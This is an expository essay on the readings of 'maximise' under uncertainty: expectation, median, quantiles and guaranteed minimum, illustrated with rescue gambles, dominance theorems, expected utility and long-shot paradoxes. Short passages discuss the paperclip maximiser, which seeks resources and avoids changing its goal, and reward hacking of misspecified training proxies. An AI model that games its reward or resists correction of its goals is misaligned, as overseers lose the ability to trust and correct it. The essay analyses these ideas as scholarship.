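# What "maximise" means under uncertainty: expectation, median, quantile and guaranteed minimum

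## What does an instruction to maximise something leave open?

To maximise a quantity is to choose, from the actions available, the one that yields the most of it. If every action has one known result, that instruction is complete. But most real actions have several possible results, some likelier than others, so no single amount describes the action. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among actions, has several ways to summarise the possible amounts as one number. The usual one is the average. Others are the median, some lower point in the spread, and the least amount the action can yield. The same actions can rank differently depending on which number is used, so a person told to maximise something under uncertainty still has to find out, or decide, which number to maximise.

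Manski (2025), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, calls maximisation "ill defined" when the consequences are so uncertain that no action is clearly best. In his minimal example, a planner must choose between two actions without knowing which of two states the world is in, and each action brings more welfare than the other in a different state. Manski argues that maximising welfare is then logically impossible, and that the planner can at most look for a reasonable way to choose.

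Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, makes the same point about charity. A donor with 200 dollars wants to do the most good. A food bank will almost certainly feed some people with the money. Another group hands out earthquake kits in a region with a 30% chance of a major earthquake over fifty years. It will do far more good than the food bank if the earthquake comes and far less if it doesn't. Buchak writes that the donor cannot simply choose the most good and has to choose the best gamble instead, which leaves open what makes one gamble better than another.

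### Four options for a rescue

Suppose the instruction is "save as many lives as possible" and a rescue coordinator can do one of four things:

- A saves 40 people for certain.
- B saves 50 people with probability 0.6, and otherwise nobody.
- C saves 1,000 people with probability 0.1, and otherwise nobody.
- D saves 45 people with probability 0.8, and otherwise 10.

An *option* is an available action together with the amounts it may yield and their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) writes lotteries as {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}, where pᵢ is the probability of the amount xᵢ and the probabilities add up to 1. In the same notation, option D is {45, 0.8; 10, 0.2}. A *reading* of "maximise" is a rule that turns an option's possible amounts and their probabilities into the one number that the chooser tries to make as large as possible.

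The *expectation*, or mean, is the sum of the possible amounts, each times its probability. With X for the amount that the option turns out to yield:

E(X) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

For C this is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100. C saves either 1,000 people or none, and 100 is the average over a large number of such attempts.

The other readings start from the *cumulative distribution*, the function that gives the chance of getting x or less:

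F(x) = P(X ≤ x)

The *τ-quantile*, where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1, is the smallest amount at which this chance has reached τ:

Q(τ) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ

*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) has the same definition. If the possible amounts are listed from worst to best and their probabilities are added up in that order, Q(τ) is the first amount at which the running total is τ or more. The *median* is Q(0.5). For B the running total is 0.4 at zero lives and 1 at 50 lives, so the median is 50. At τ = 0.25 the total is already high enough at zero lives, so B's quantile is 0. Equivalently, for options with finitely many possible amounts, Q(τ) is the largest amount that the option has a better than 1 − τ chance of reaching. The median is then the most people that the coordinator has a better than even chance of saving, and the 0.25-quantile is the most that the coordinator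 has a better than 75% chance of saving.

The *guaranteed minimum* is the 0-quantile. It needs a formula of its own, because every x whatsoever satisfies F(x) ≥ 0:

Q(0) = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) = 1

In the table, bold type marks the highest value in each column of readings.

| Option | Cumulative distribution F(x) | Expectation | Median | 0.25-quantile | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
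| A | 0 below 40; 1 from 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |
| B | 0 below 0; 0.4 from 0; 1 from 50 | 30 | **50** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 below 0; 0.9 from 0; 1 from 1,000 | **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 below 10; 0.2 from 10; 1 from 45 | 38 | 45 | **45** | 10 |

A coordinator who maximises the expectation takes C, but maximising the median leads to B, the 0.25-quantile to D, and the guaranteed minimum to A. An instruction to maximise "a quantile" without naming τ would not settle the choice either, because A is best for τ up to 0.2, then D up to 0.4, B up to 0.9, and C above that.

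All of these readings have been studied. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, treats the quantile rules as one family, from maximising the worst result (maxmin) at the lowest quantile to maximising the best result (maxmax) at the highest. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) obtains quantile preferences by replacing the expectation with a quantile, and interprets a lower τ as more concern with low results. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the same idea value-at-risk, the level of utility that an agent can guarantee with high probability. Averaging is the usual practice, as Manski observes, but a planner who has probabilities does not have to average. Manski holds that any rule has a claim to be reasonable if it respects dominance, which means it never prefers an option that is no more likely than a rival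 to exceed any amount and less likely to exceed some amount. No option in the table dominates another.

### Why all four choices obey the instruction

"Save as many lives as possible" ranks amounts. Saving 1,000 is better than saving 50, 50 is better than 45, and so on. All four coordinators accept that ranking. Each would choose saving 45 lives for certain over saving 40 for certain, because the expectation, the median, every other quantile and the guaranteed minimum of a certain amount all equal that amount. So no set of choices among certain results could show which reading a coordinator follows. The readings can differ only when at least one option is a spread of possible results, and the ranking of amounts doesn't determine which option is better in those cases unless one option dominates.

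The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that ranking prizes from worst to best does not settle which of two lotteries has the higher average value. One 50–50 lottery has prizes with the values 2 and 4, and another has prizes with the values 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. But if the numbers record only the ranking, the top prize could just as well have the value 10, and then the averages are 3 and 5 and the second lottery looks better. Lives, unlike arbitrary prizes, come with a natural spacing, since 1,000 people are twenty times as many as 50. Even so, using the count to justify maximising the expectation requires a further premise, that a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people is worth exactly as much as saving 100 for certain, and this does not follow from "more is better".

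Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make a similar point with a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do in light of all the facts. The driver still ought to slow down. Replace the possible collision with a mud puddle, keeping the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes the same, and the advice changes. They take the diagnosis from the philosopher Allan Gibbard: knowing which act is best in each situation yields only an order of the sure alternatives, while a decision under uncertainty depends also on how far apart they are. (Gibbard's diagnosis assumes that the size of the stakes should count. A median maximiser would deny this.)

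Taken literally, "as many as possible" might mean C, because C could save 1,000 people, the most that any option could. This reading is the maxmax rule, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. A coordinator who followed it consistently would pass up saving 1,000 people for certain to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,001, which hardly anyone who gives the instruction wants.

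Another literal interpretation is to pick the option most likely to turn out best. Kolodny and MacFarlane's main example counts heavily against it. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody above ground knows which, and flood water is rising. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither, yet that option has no chance of turning out best, because blocking the right shaft would save one more miner. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one has an expectation of 5 survivors and a median, 0.25-quantile and guaranteed minimum of 0. Blocking neither saves 9 for certain, so it does better on all four columns in the table above.

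*Risky Moral Decisions*, from the National High School Ethics Bowl, describes another mine rescue in which the readings again favour different choices. A rescuer called Faisal can go to a small shaft, where he will almost certainly save ten miners, or to a large one, where he has a 15% chance of saving 90. The large shaft has the higher expected number of lives saved (13.5 against 9), but the small shaft has the higher median (10 against 0). Faisal feels torn, and an order to save as many miners as he can would not help him choose.

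### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial agent whose only goal is that there be more paperclips. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, an AI Alignment Forum entry from 2015, starts by describing the agent as taking "the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips". This description is complete if the agent knows what each action will yield. But suppose the four options yield paperclips instead of lives, and the agent believes that A will yield 40, while C will probably yield none but may yield 1,000. The description doesn't determine which of these two leads to "the greatest number", because it doesn't specify whether to compare them by expectation, median, another quantile or guaranteed minimum.

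Yudkowsky's next sentence makes the agent's utility linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each lasts. Utility assigns a number to each outcome, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is defined so that the chooser prefers the option with the highest expected utility. If we ignore the seconds, we can write u(x) = ax + b, where x is the number of paperclips and a is greater than zero. Then E(u(X)) = aE(X) + b, so the option with the highest expected utility also has the highest expected number of paperclips, and the agent takes C. This choice depends on maximising expected utility as well as on linearity, since an agent that maximised the median of the same utility would take B.

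The second sentence selects one of several readings of the first, although the phrase that joins them, "Or in more detail", makes it look like a restatement. "Specifically", in an earlier wording of Yudkowsky's entry, had the same effect. Further on, the agent prefers whichever action "it expects to lead to more paperclips", where "expects" could have either of two senses. In everyday English, to expect something is to think it likely, and anyone who takes C should expect, with 90% confidence, to get nothing. In the mathematical sense, the expectation of C is 100. The ambiguity probably doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's uses of the example, such as the claim that the agent would seek matter and energy and would avoid changing its own goal, but it matters for anyone who takes the first sentence as a specification.

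### Unknown probabilities and wrong quantities

An instruction to maximise may also specify the wrong quantity or depend on probabilities that are wrong or unknown. Both defects are easy to confuse with a failure to say which reading of "maximise" is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. Any of the three can be faulty on its own. The rescue coordinator knows every probability and counts the right thing, but has no rule for combining the two.

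Suppose instead that the coordinator has decided to maximise the expectation but knows only that C's chance of success is between 0.02 and 0.2. C's expectation is therefore between 20 and 200, while A's is 40, so the coordinator can't tell which option has the higher expectation. Buchak gives the example of a trip to the beach with utility 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot. Its expected utility ranges from 3.3 to 4.7, depending on which of several plausible forecasts the traveller uses. Buchak distinguishes attitudes to this kind of ignorance, called ambiguity, from attitudes to risk with known probabilities.

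The term "maxmin" can refer to either rule, which makes the two harder to keep apart. Rostek warns against confusing the rule that ranks options by their worst result with a rule due to Gilboa and Schmeidler, which ranks them by their lowest expectation across the candidate sets of probabilities. If C's chance lies between 0.05 and 0.2, C scores 50 on Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and beats A. But C's guaranteed minimum is still 0, so A wins on the guaranteed-minimum reading, which depends only on which results are possible.

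Measuring the wrong quantity is a separate fault. A coordinator might count people pulled from the water when the point was how many survive the week. Yudkowsky's definition also changes the quantity, from paperclips to paperclips times seconds, so one clip lasting a million seconds is worth a million clips lasting one second each. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in AI training. Developers cannot observe the objective they care about, so they train on a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified whenever its order of preference differs from the true objective's. A perfect proxy would fix this, but developers would still have to choose between the expectation, the median and the other readings of "maximise". The standard account of reward hacking already uses the expectation. Skalse and colleagues,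 whose definition the survey adopts, count it as reward hacking when optimising an imperfect proxy lowers *expected* performance on the true objective. A system that moved from A to C would not be reward hacking by this definition, because the expectation rises from 40 lives to 100, even though the median falls from 40 to none.

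## When do the readings agree?

Although each of the four rescue options wins on one reading of "maximise", the readings can still agree on some comparisons. Suppose the coordinator finds a fifth option, E, which saves 45 people for certain. No reading puts A or D ahead of E, because A saves 40 for certain and D saves 45 at best and 10 at worst.

### Dominance

E dominates both A and D. Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance* in full, and in terms of cumulative distributions X dominates Y if

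F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) for every amount x, and F_X(x) < F_Y(x) for some x

A lower curve means a smaller chance of a low result. *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites work on this relation going back to 1962.

Dominance compares chances, so a dominant option can still turn out worse. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) gives the example of two tickets on a coin toss. One pays 1 dollar on heads and the other pays 2 dollars on tails. If the coin lands heads, the tails ticket pays nothing. It still dominates, because it is equally likely to pay at least 1 dollar and more likely to pay at least 2. Tarsney argues that nobody could reason their way to a dominated option, because for any outcome it might produce, the dominant option is at least as likely to produce one at least as good.

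All the readings respect dominance. If X's curve never lies above Y's, it cannot reach the height τ at a smaller amount than Y's does, so Q_X(τ) ≥ Q_Y(τ) at every τ. Likewise, X is certain to reach any amount that Y is certain to reach, so its guaranteed minimum is at least as high. For the expectation, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, use the identity

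E(X) − E(Y) = ∫ (F_Y(x) − F_X(x)) dx

The right-hand side is the area between the two curves, counted as positive where X's curve is lower and negative where it is higher. Between 10 and 45 lives, E's curve is 0.2 below D's, so the area is 0.2 × 35 = 7, the difference between their expectations, 45 and 38. If X dominates Y, some of the area is positive and none is negative, so X has the higher expectation, provided both expectations are finite.

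The expectation always ranks a dominant option above the one it dominates, but a single quantile may rank them equally. E and D tie at every τ above 0.2, including the 0.25-quantile and the median. A median maximiser who tosses a coin between them and ends up with D has followed the rule correctly, yet D has a one-in-five chance of saving 35 fewer people than E and never saves more. A quantile maximiser therefore needs a tie-breaker, such as the expectation. Manski showed in *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) that quantile maximisation satisfies a weak form of dominance: it never ranks the dominated option higher, but it may rank the two equally. Rostek reports a theorem by Christopher Chambers that, among rules that use only the ranking of the amounts, quantile rules are essentially the only ones that satisfy even this weak form.

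### When the curves cross

Dominance is also the only case in which the quantile readings never contradict each other. If X and Y have different curves and neither dominates, then F_X(a) < F_Y(a) for some amount a, and F_X(b) > F_Y(b) for some amount b.

- Pick any τ strictly between F_X(a) and F_Y(a). Y's curve has reached τ by a and X's has not, so Q_Y(τ) ≤ a < Q_X(τ).
- Pick any τ′ strictly between F_Y(b) and F_X(b). By the same reasoning, Q_X(τ′) ≤ b < Q_Y(τ′).

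So X is better at τ and Y is better at τ′. For E and B, we can take a = 20 lives and b = 47. At τ = 0.3 the quantile is 45 for E and 0 for B, and at τ′ = 0.7 it is 45 for E and 50 for B. The instruction "maximise some quantile or other" is therefore sufficient only when one option dominates the rest.

| Rival of E | Relation | E has the higher quantile | Rival has the higher quantile | Higher expectation |
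|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E dominates | at every τ | never | E |
| D | E dominates | for τ up to 0.2 | never | E |
| B | curves cross | for τ up to 0.4 | for τ above 0.4 | E |
| C | curves cross | for τ up to 0.9 | for τ above 0.9 | C |

In the last two rows the curves cross once, and the quantile readings switch from the safer option to the riskier one at the crossing. Manski first noticed this pattern, and de Castro, Galvao and colleagues restate it in terms of spreads in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (2020). Y is a *quantile-preserving spread* of X if the two have the same quantile q at some level, and Y's curve is at least as high as X's below q and no higher from q upwards. Y then makes extreme results in both directions more likely. An option that saves nobody with probability 0.3, 45 people with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.3 is a quantile-preserving spread of E,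 since both have a median of 45. Up to the level where the quantiles match, a quantile maximiser does at least as well with the safer option, and above it at least as well with the riskier one. The same is true of E and B, whose curves cross at 45 lives, although the two share no quantile.

The expectation doesn't follow this pattern, because it depends on the sizes of the areas on either side of the crossing. Against C, E is ahead by 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 below 45 lives and behind by 0.1 × 955 = 95.5 above it, so C's expectation is higher by 55. Against B, E is ahead by 18 and behind by 3, so E's expectation is higher by 15. The riskier option has the higher expectation in the first comparison and the safer option has it in the second, so the level of the crossing alone doesn't determine which is higher.

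### Symmetric options and small spreads

The mean and the median often agree even when no option dominates. If an option's possible amounts are distributed symmetrically around a centre, that centre is both its mean and its median, so the two readings rank symmetric options the same way. Lower quantiles may still rank them differently. Suppose two investments have bell-shaped (normal) returns, the first with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the second with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5. The first has the higher mean and median, but the second has the higher 0.25-quantile, at 41.6 against 36.5. Their quantile curves cross at about τ = 0.37. If the standard deviations were equal, one curve would be a shifted copy of the other, and the investment with the higher mean would dominate.

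For lopsided options there is a limit on how far apart the two can be. With μ for the mean, m for the median and σ for the standard deviation:

|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ

The middle step holds because the median minimises the average distance to the possible amounts. The last step holds because an average distance cannot exceed the square root of the average squared distance. So the mean and the median are never more than one standard deviation apart. If two options' means differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations, the mean and the median therefore rank the options the same way.

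This bound is useful for options whose results vary little, but it barely constrains C, whose standard deviation is 300 lives. It is also weaker for low quantiles, since a τ-quantile can lie as much as σ√((1 − τ)/τ) below the mean. This is 1.7 standard deviations at τ = 0.25 and almost 10 at τ = 0.01. The distance grows without limit as τ approaches 0, so no bound of this kind restricts how far the guaranteed minimum can fall below the mean.

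### Adding background uncertainty

So far we have considered each option on its own. But the coordinator may care about a larger total, such as how many people in the region survive the year, and most of that total is uncertain whatever the coordinator does. If Z is the part that the choice does not affect, the coordinator is choosing between X + Z and Y + Z.

Pomatto and colleagues prove that if E(X) > E(Y), there is some noise Z, independent of both options, for which X + Z dominates Y + Z. No independent noise can make an option dominate another whose expectation is equal or higher. For any finite list of options with different expectations, a single Z can make each option dominate all those with lower expectations. A median maximiser who applies the median to the totals will then never rank an option above one with a higher expectation.

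The reason is easiest to see with C and E. Fix any total that the coordinator might hope to reach. E makes the difference if the background falls short of it by 45 or less. C makes the difference if the background falls short by up to 1,000, but only one time in ten. If every shortfall in that range is about equally likely, the two chances stand in the ratio 45 to 0.1 × 1,000, or 45 to 100, which is the ratio of the expectations. In general, the gap between the two cumulative curves at a total s becomes

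F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) f_Z(s − t) dt

where f_Z is the density of the noise. When f_Z is nearly flat over the range where the options differ, this integral has the same sign as the area between the original curves.

Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same proportion with each step away from its centre: f_Z(x) = e^(−|x|/ρ)/2ρ. With ρ = 500 lives, its standard deviation is about 700. Without the background, E has a median of 45 and C a median of 0. With it, E's median is 45 above the background's centre and C's is almost 50 above it. C dominates E once ρ reaches about 500, so C now ranks above E on every quantile reading, where before it did so only at the highest quantiles.

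### How wide and how heavy-tailed the noise must be

The noise density has to be flat enough at every total, however extreme. Bounded noise fails for a pair such as E and B. E has the higher expectation, but B's best result is 50 and E's is only 45, so B can reach higher totals than E can once the noise is added. Bell-shaped noise also fails, however wide it is, because its density falls faster and faster away from the centre. Far enough out, the chance of reaching a total depends almost entirely on an option's best result, so B is more likely than E to reach very high totals. Pomatto and colleagues show that for such pairs the average of e^(tZ) must be infinite for some t. Exponential tails, like those of the Laplace distribution, are heavy enough and still allow a finite mean and variance.

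A median maximiser agrees with an expectation maximiser under weaker conditions than this. Very wide bell-shaped noise is enough, because it is almost flat around its middle. The heavy tails matter for agreement at the extreme quantiles.

Pomatto and colleagues compare not betting with a bet that wins 12 dollars or loses 10 with equal probability. They construct noise with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars that makes the bet dominant, and note that people bear risks of that size from unemployment and house prices. Their noise is 99% bell-shaped, which is partly why it has to be so wide. With Laplace noise throughout, a standard deviation of about 86 dollars is enough for the same bet. They also give a single noise distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 3,000 dollars, that works for every pair of lotteries paying between −10 and 10 dollars whose expectations differ by at least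 1 dollar.

If two options have equal expectations, noise cannot make either dominant, so by the crossing argument some quantile readings will still disagree (unless the noise makes the totals identical). Pomatto and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. Suitable noise makes the lower-variance option better for everyone who maximises the expectation of an increasing function that gives each further unit no more weight than the last. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends this to options that also have equal variances and differ only in their third or higher moments, but neither result helps a median maximiser choose.

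### Tarsney's argument and the objections to it

Tarsney independently reached a similar result and built a theory of rational choice on it, in which an option is permissible exactly when no alternative dominates it. On its own, that theory looks far too permissive, because it would allow someone to take a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that anyone who cares about the total value in the world is deeply uncertain about that total, since nobody knows how many sentient beings there are or how well their lives go. A tail at least as heavy as an exponential one is hard to avoid, because giving any credence to a heavy-tailed hypothesis gives the overall distribution a heavy tail. Tarsney puts the width of this distribution at the value of a billion lives or more.

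Much less than that produces close agreement with the expectation in ordinary cases. Tarsney assumes a Laplace background that lies within 500 lives of its centre with 95% probability, and considers a gamble that causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two people with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. The gamble has a positive expectation if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above roughly 0.2523. But if the prize is 2,000 lives, the expectation is positive from p = 0.00025, while dominance requires about 0.003, twelve times as much. (C would not dominate E against this background, which is only a third as wide as the one above.) If the probability is small enough, the gamble doesn't dominate however large the prize. Tarsney counts this as a merit, because it leaves people free to refuse tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. It also means that the readings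 can still disagree about such gambles, where they differ most.

Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah to answer the objection that uncertainty about distant galaxies should not affect what a rescuer ought to do here. Methuselah is the only sentient being in the universe, and he can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will later give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a very wide distribution, the sure option no longer guarantees 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he hopes for.

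The reply works for Methuselah, who will experience the total himself, but not everyone accepts that it applies to distant strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes separability principles, on which an option is better overall if it is better for some people and equivalent for everyone else, so unaffected people make no difference to the comparison. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any sure good. Among the less plausible implications of rejecting this view, he lists rankings that depend on remote events our choices don't affect. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, by Kosonen, includes among the arguments against the view that dominance and separability are jointly inconsistent, so a defender of separability may have to give up something too.

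Tarsney also concedes that the argument is incomplete if the universe is infinite, since it is unclear how to add a rescue to an infinite total. Background noise also doesn't help rank options by their guaranteed minimum. C dominates E only if the noise has no lower limit, and then no option has a guaranteed minimum.

The most serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to someone who wants the total to be large. If "save as many lives as possible" refers to the lives that this rescue saves, the background is not part of the quantity, however uncertain it is, and the coordinator faces the same disagreement as before.

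## Does speaking of utility settle the matter in favour of expectation?

Decision theorists often say that a rational agent maximises utility, rather than lives or paperclips, and they nearly always mean expected utility. The usual basis for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem is about the expectation of utility, which they construct from a person's preferences between gambles, so it doesn't follow that someone who wants to save lives should maximise the expected number of lives. Speaking only of "utility" can hide this distinction and make it seem that anyone who follows the median or the guaranteed minimum has made a mistake in logic.

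### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Suppose the coordinator can face mixtures of options. The mixture {L, p; N, 1 − p} leads to option L with probability p and to option N otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem, the coordinator's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options L and M, the coordinator finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L.
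- *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then for some p the coordinator is indifferent between M and the mixture {L, p; N, 1 − p}.
- *Independence*: L is at least as good as M exactly when {L, p; N, 1 − p} is at least as good as {M, p; N, 1 − p}, for every N and every p above 0.

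In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) defends all four axioms. He argues for independence on the grounds that if two gambles give the same chance of an outcome N, then N should make no difference to the choice between them. Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for the sake of a better restaurant. This can look odd, but Carlsmith accepts it because the risk can be far smaller than that of dying on a walk of a few blocks.

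Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher value of

E(u(X)) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

The main step of the proof, as Carlsmith presents it, defines utility as a probability. The worst result, saving nobody, has a utility of 0, and the best, saving 1,000 people, has a utility of 1. The utility of saving any number in between is the probability p at which the coordinator is indifferent between saving that number for certain and a gamble that saves 1,000 people with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. Suppose the coordinator's answers are 0.1 for ten people, 0.2 for 40, 0.212 for 45 and 0.224 for 50.

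Independence then lets us replace each amount in an option with the gamble that the coordinator finds equally good. Option D, which saves 45 people with probability 0.8 and otherwise 10, becomes a 0.8 × 0.212 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.19 chance of saving 1,000. Option B becomes a 0.134 chance, and C was already a 0.1 chance. A is highest, at 0.2, so this coordinator chooses A.

The averaging in this calculation is the ordinary rule for combining the probabilities of a two-stage lottery. So in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense of utility, maximising utility means, by construction, maximising its expectation.

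### Utility need not be linear in lives

For utility to be proportional to the number of lives saved, the coordinator would have to be indifferent between saving 40 people for certain and a 0.04 chance of saving 1,000, and likewise for every other number of people. None of the four axioms requires this, and a coordinator who takes A and one who takes C can both satisfy them all. A paperclip maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips can also satisfy them, although it would often choose differently from Yudkowsky's version, whose utility is linear in that number. Carlsmith says explicitly that expected utility theory makes choices consistent with one another but leaves the chooser to decide which risks are worth taking.

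Philosophers disagree about whether utility measures something real, such as how good an outcome is, or merely describes preferences in numbers. If it only describes preferences, a coordinator who is torn between A and C can't use "maximise expected utility" to decide which to prefer. If it measures goodness, the advice has content, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem shows only that the coordinator maximises the expectation of *some* function, which may not be the one that measures goodness. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes expected value theory from expected utility theory, which allows someone to prefer a sure good to any gamble with the same expected value. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that the usual arguments for expected moral value fail to favour it over risk-averse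 rivals, then offers a new one based on series of decisions.

### How a curved utility expresses caution

The cautious coordinator's answers above follow the formula u(x) = √(x/1,000). This function is *concave*, which means that each further life adds less utility than the one before. A chooser with a concave utility function never prefers a gamble to a sure amount equal to its expectation. With this particular curve, the coordinator would find A as good as saving 40 lives for certain, D as good as saving about 36, B as good as saving 18, and C as good as saving only 10, even though C's expectation is 100.

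Other utility curves lead to other choices. A coordinator whose utility is 1 for saving 50 people or more and 0 for saving fewer takes B, because B has the best chance of reaching 50. One whose utility is 0 for saving fewer than 10 people, 1 for 10 to 44 and 2 for 45 or more takes D. Each of the four options is therefore the best choice for some expected-utility maximiser who never prefers fewer lives to more. So we cannot tell from a choice of B whether the coordinator maximises a median or an expectation.

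### Why the median and the minimum do not fit

We can tell the two apart by looking at a pair of choices. A median maximiser prefers B to A, because B's median is 50 and A's is 40. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a storm grounds every crew and nobody is saved, whichever option the coordinator picked.

| Option | Amounts and probabilities with the storm | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 people with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 40 |
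| B | 50 people with probability 0.36, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The median maximiser now prefers A. This reversal violates independence, because the storm is equally likely under both options and has the same result under both. An expected-utility maximiser would not reverse their preference, whatever their utility function. Adding the risk of a storm multiplies the difference in expected utility between the options by 0.6, so its sign stays the same.

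Von Neumann and Morgenstern also construct utility from the probabilities at which someone is indifferent between a gamble and a certain outcome, and a median maximiser may have no such probabilities. Consider a gamble that saves 1,000 people with probability p and otherwise nobody. Its median is 1,000 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no value of p makes it as good as saving 40 people for certain. Rostek points out that a quantile maximiser always values a gamble at one of the amounts it can yield, whereas an expected-utility maximiser may value it at something in between. A quantile maximiser's choices also depend only on how utility ranks the amounts, so maximising median utility and maximising median lives saved lead to the same choices.

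The guaranteed minimum violates continuity more drastically. Someone who maximises it prefers saving 1,000 people to saving 40, and saving 40 to saving none. But a gamble on saving 1,000 has a minimum of 0 unless success is certain, so they would choose the sure 40 even if the gamble carried only a one-in-a-trillion risk of saving nobody. This also violates Carlsmith's version of continuity, which requires only that a small enough risk be acceptable. The guaranteed minimum violates independence too, but more mildly. Mixing each of two options with a chance of saving nobody gives both a minimum of 0, which turns a preference between them into a tie but never reverses it.

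These violations are mistakes only if rationality requires the axioms. The theorem shows only that a chooser who accepts all four can't follow the median or the minimum. The strongest rivals to maximising expectation gain support from cases where the expectation includes very large amounts.

### Long shots

In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected prize is

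½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, so someone who maximises expected money would give up any finite sum to play once. Yet half of all games pay 2 dollars. The median and the guaranteed minimum are both 2, and even the 0.9-quantile is only 16.

A concave utility solves the problem for money. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as 4 dollars for certain. But the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough that their *utilities* are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and such prizes exist whenever utility has no upper limit. Every mixture with a positive chance of playing then has infinite expected utility, so no probability makes the mixture exactly as good as a modest sure prize. A chooser who wants continuity to hold for such games therefore needs a bounded utility. Carlsmith notes that the proof he presents assumes one.

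Infinite expectations also fail to rank some options that seem easy to rank. The Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, but both have infinite expectation. Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger consequence, involving two separate St Petersburg games with prizes in utility. Whatever the second game pays out, the player would swap the winnings for a chance to play the first, even though the first game is not better than the second.

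Pascal's mugging needs no infinite series. A stranger asks for 5 dollars and promises to use otherworldly powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. The victim finds the story absurd but gives it a probability above zero. If the victim maximises expected lives, the stranger can get the money by naming a large enough number. Bigger promises are less believable, but the victim avoids paying only if the probability of the promise falls at least as fast as the number grows. A few extra symbols can make a number vastly larger without making the story much more complicated, so such a steep fall is hard to justify.

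Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from these two cases that we shouldn't maximise expected utility, because someone who does will very probably, and needlessly, end up poor and close to death.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty goes beyond expected utility. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹.

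The readings of "maximise" imply very different stopping points:

| What the ticket-holder maximises | Trades accepted | Chance that the final ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum of years | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25-quantile of years | 287 | 75.04% |
| Median years | 692 | 50.04% |
| Expected logarithm of 1 + years | about 1,000 | 37% |
| Expected years | 50,000 | less than one in 10²¹ |

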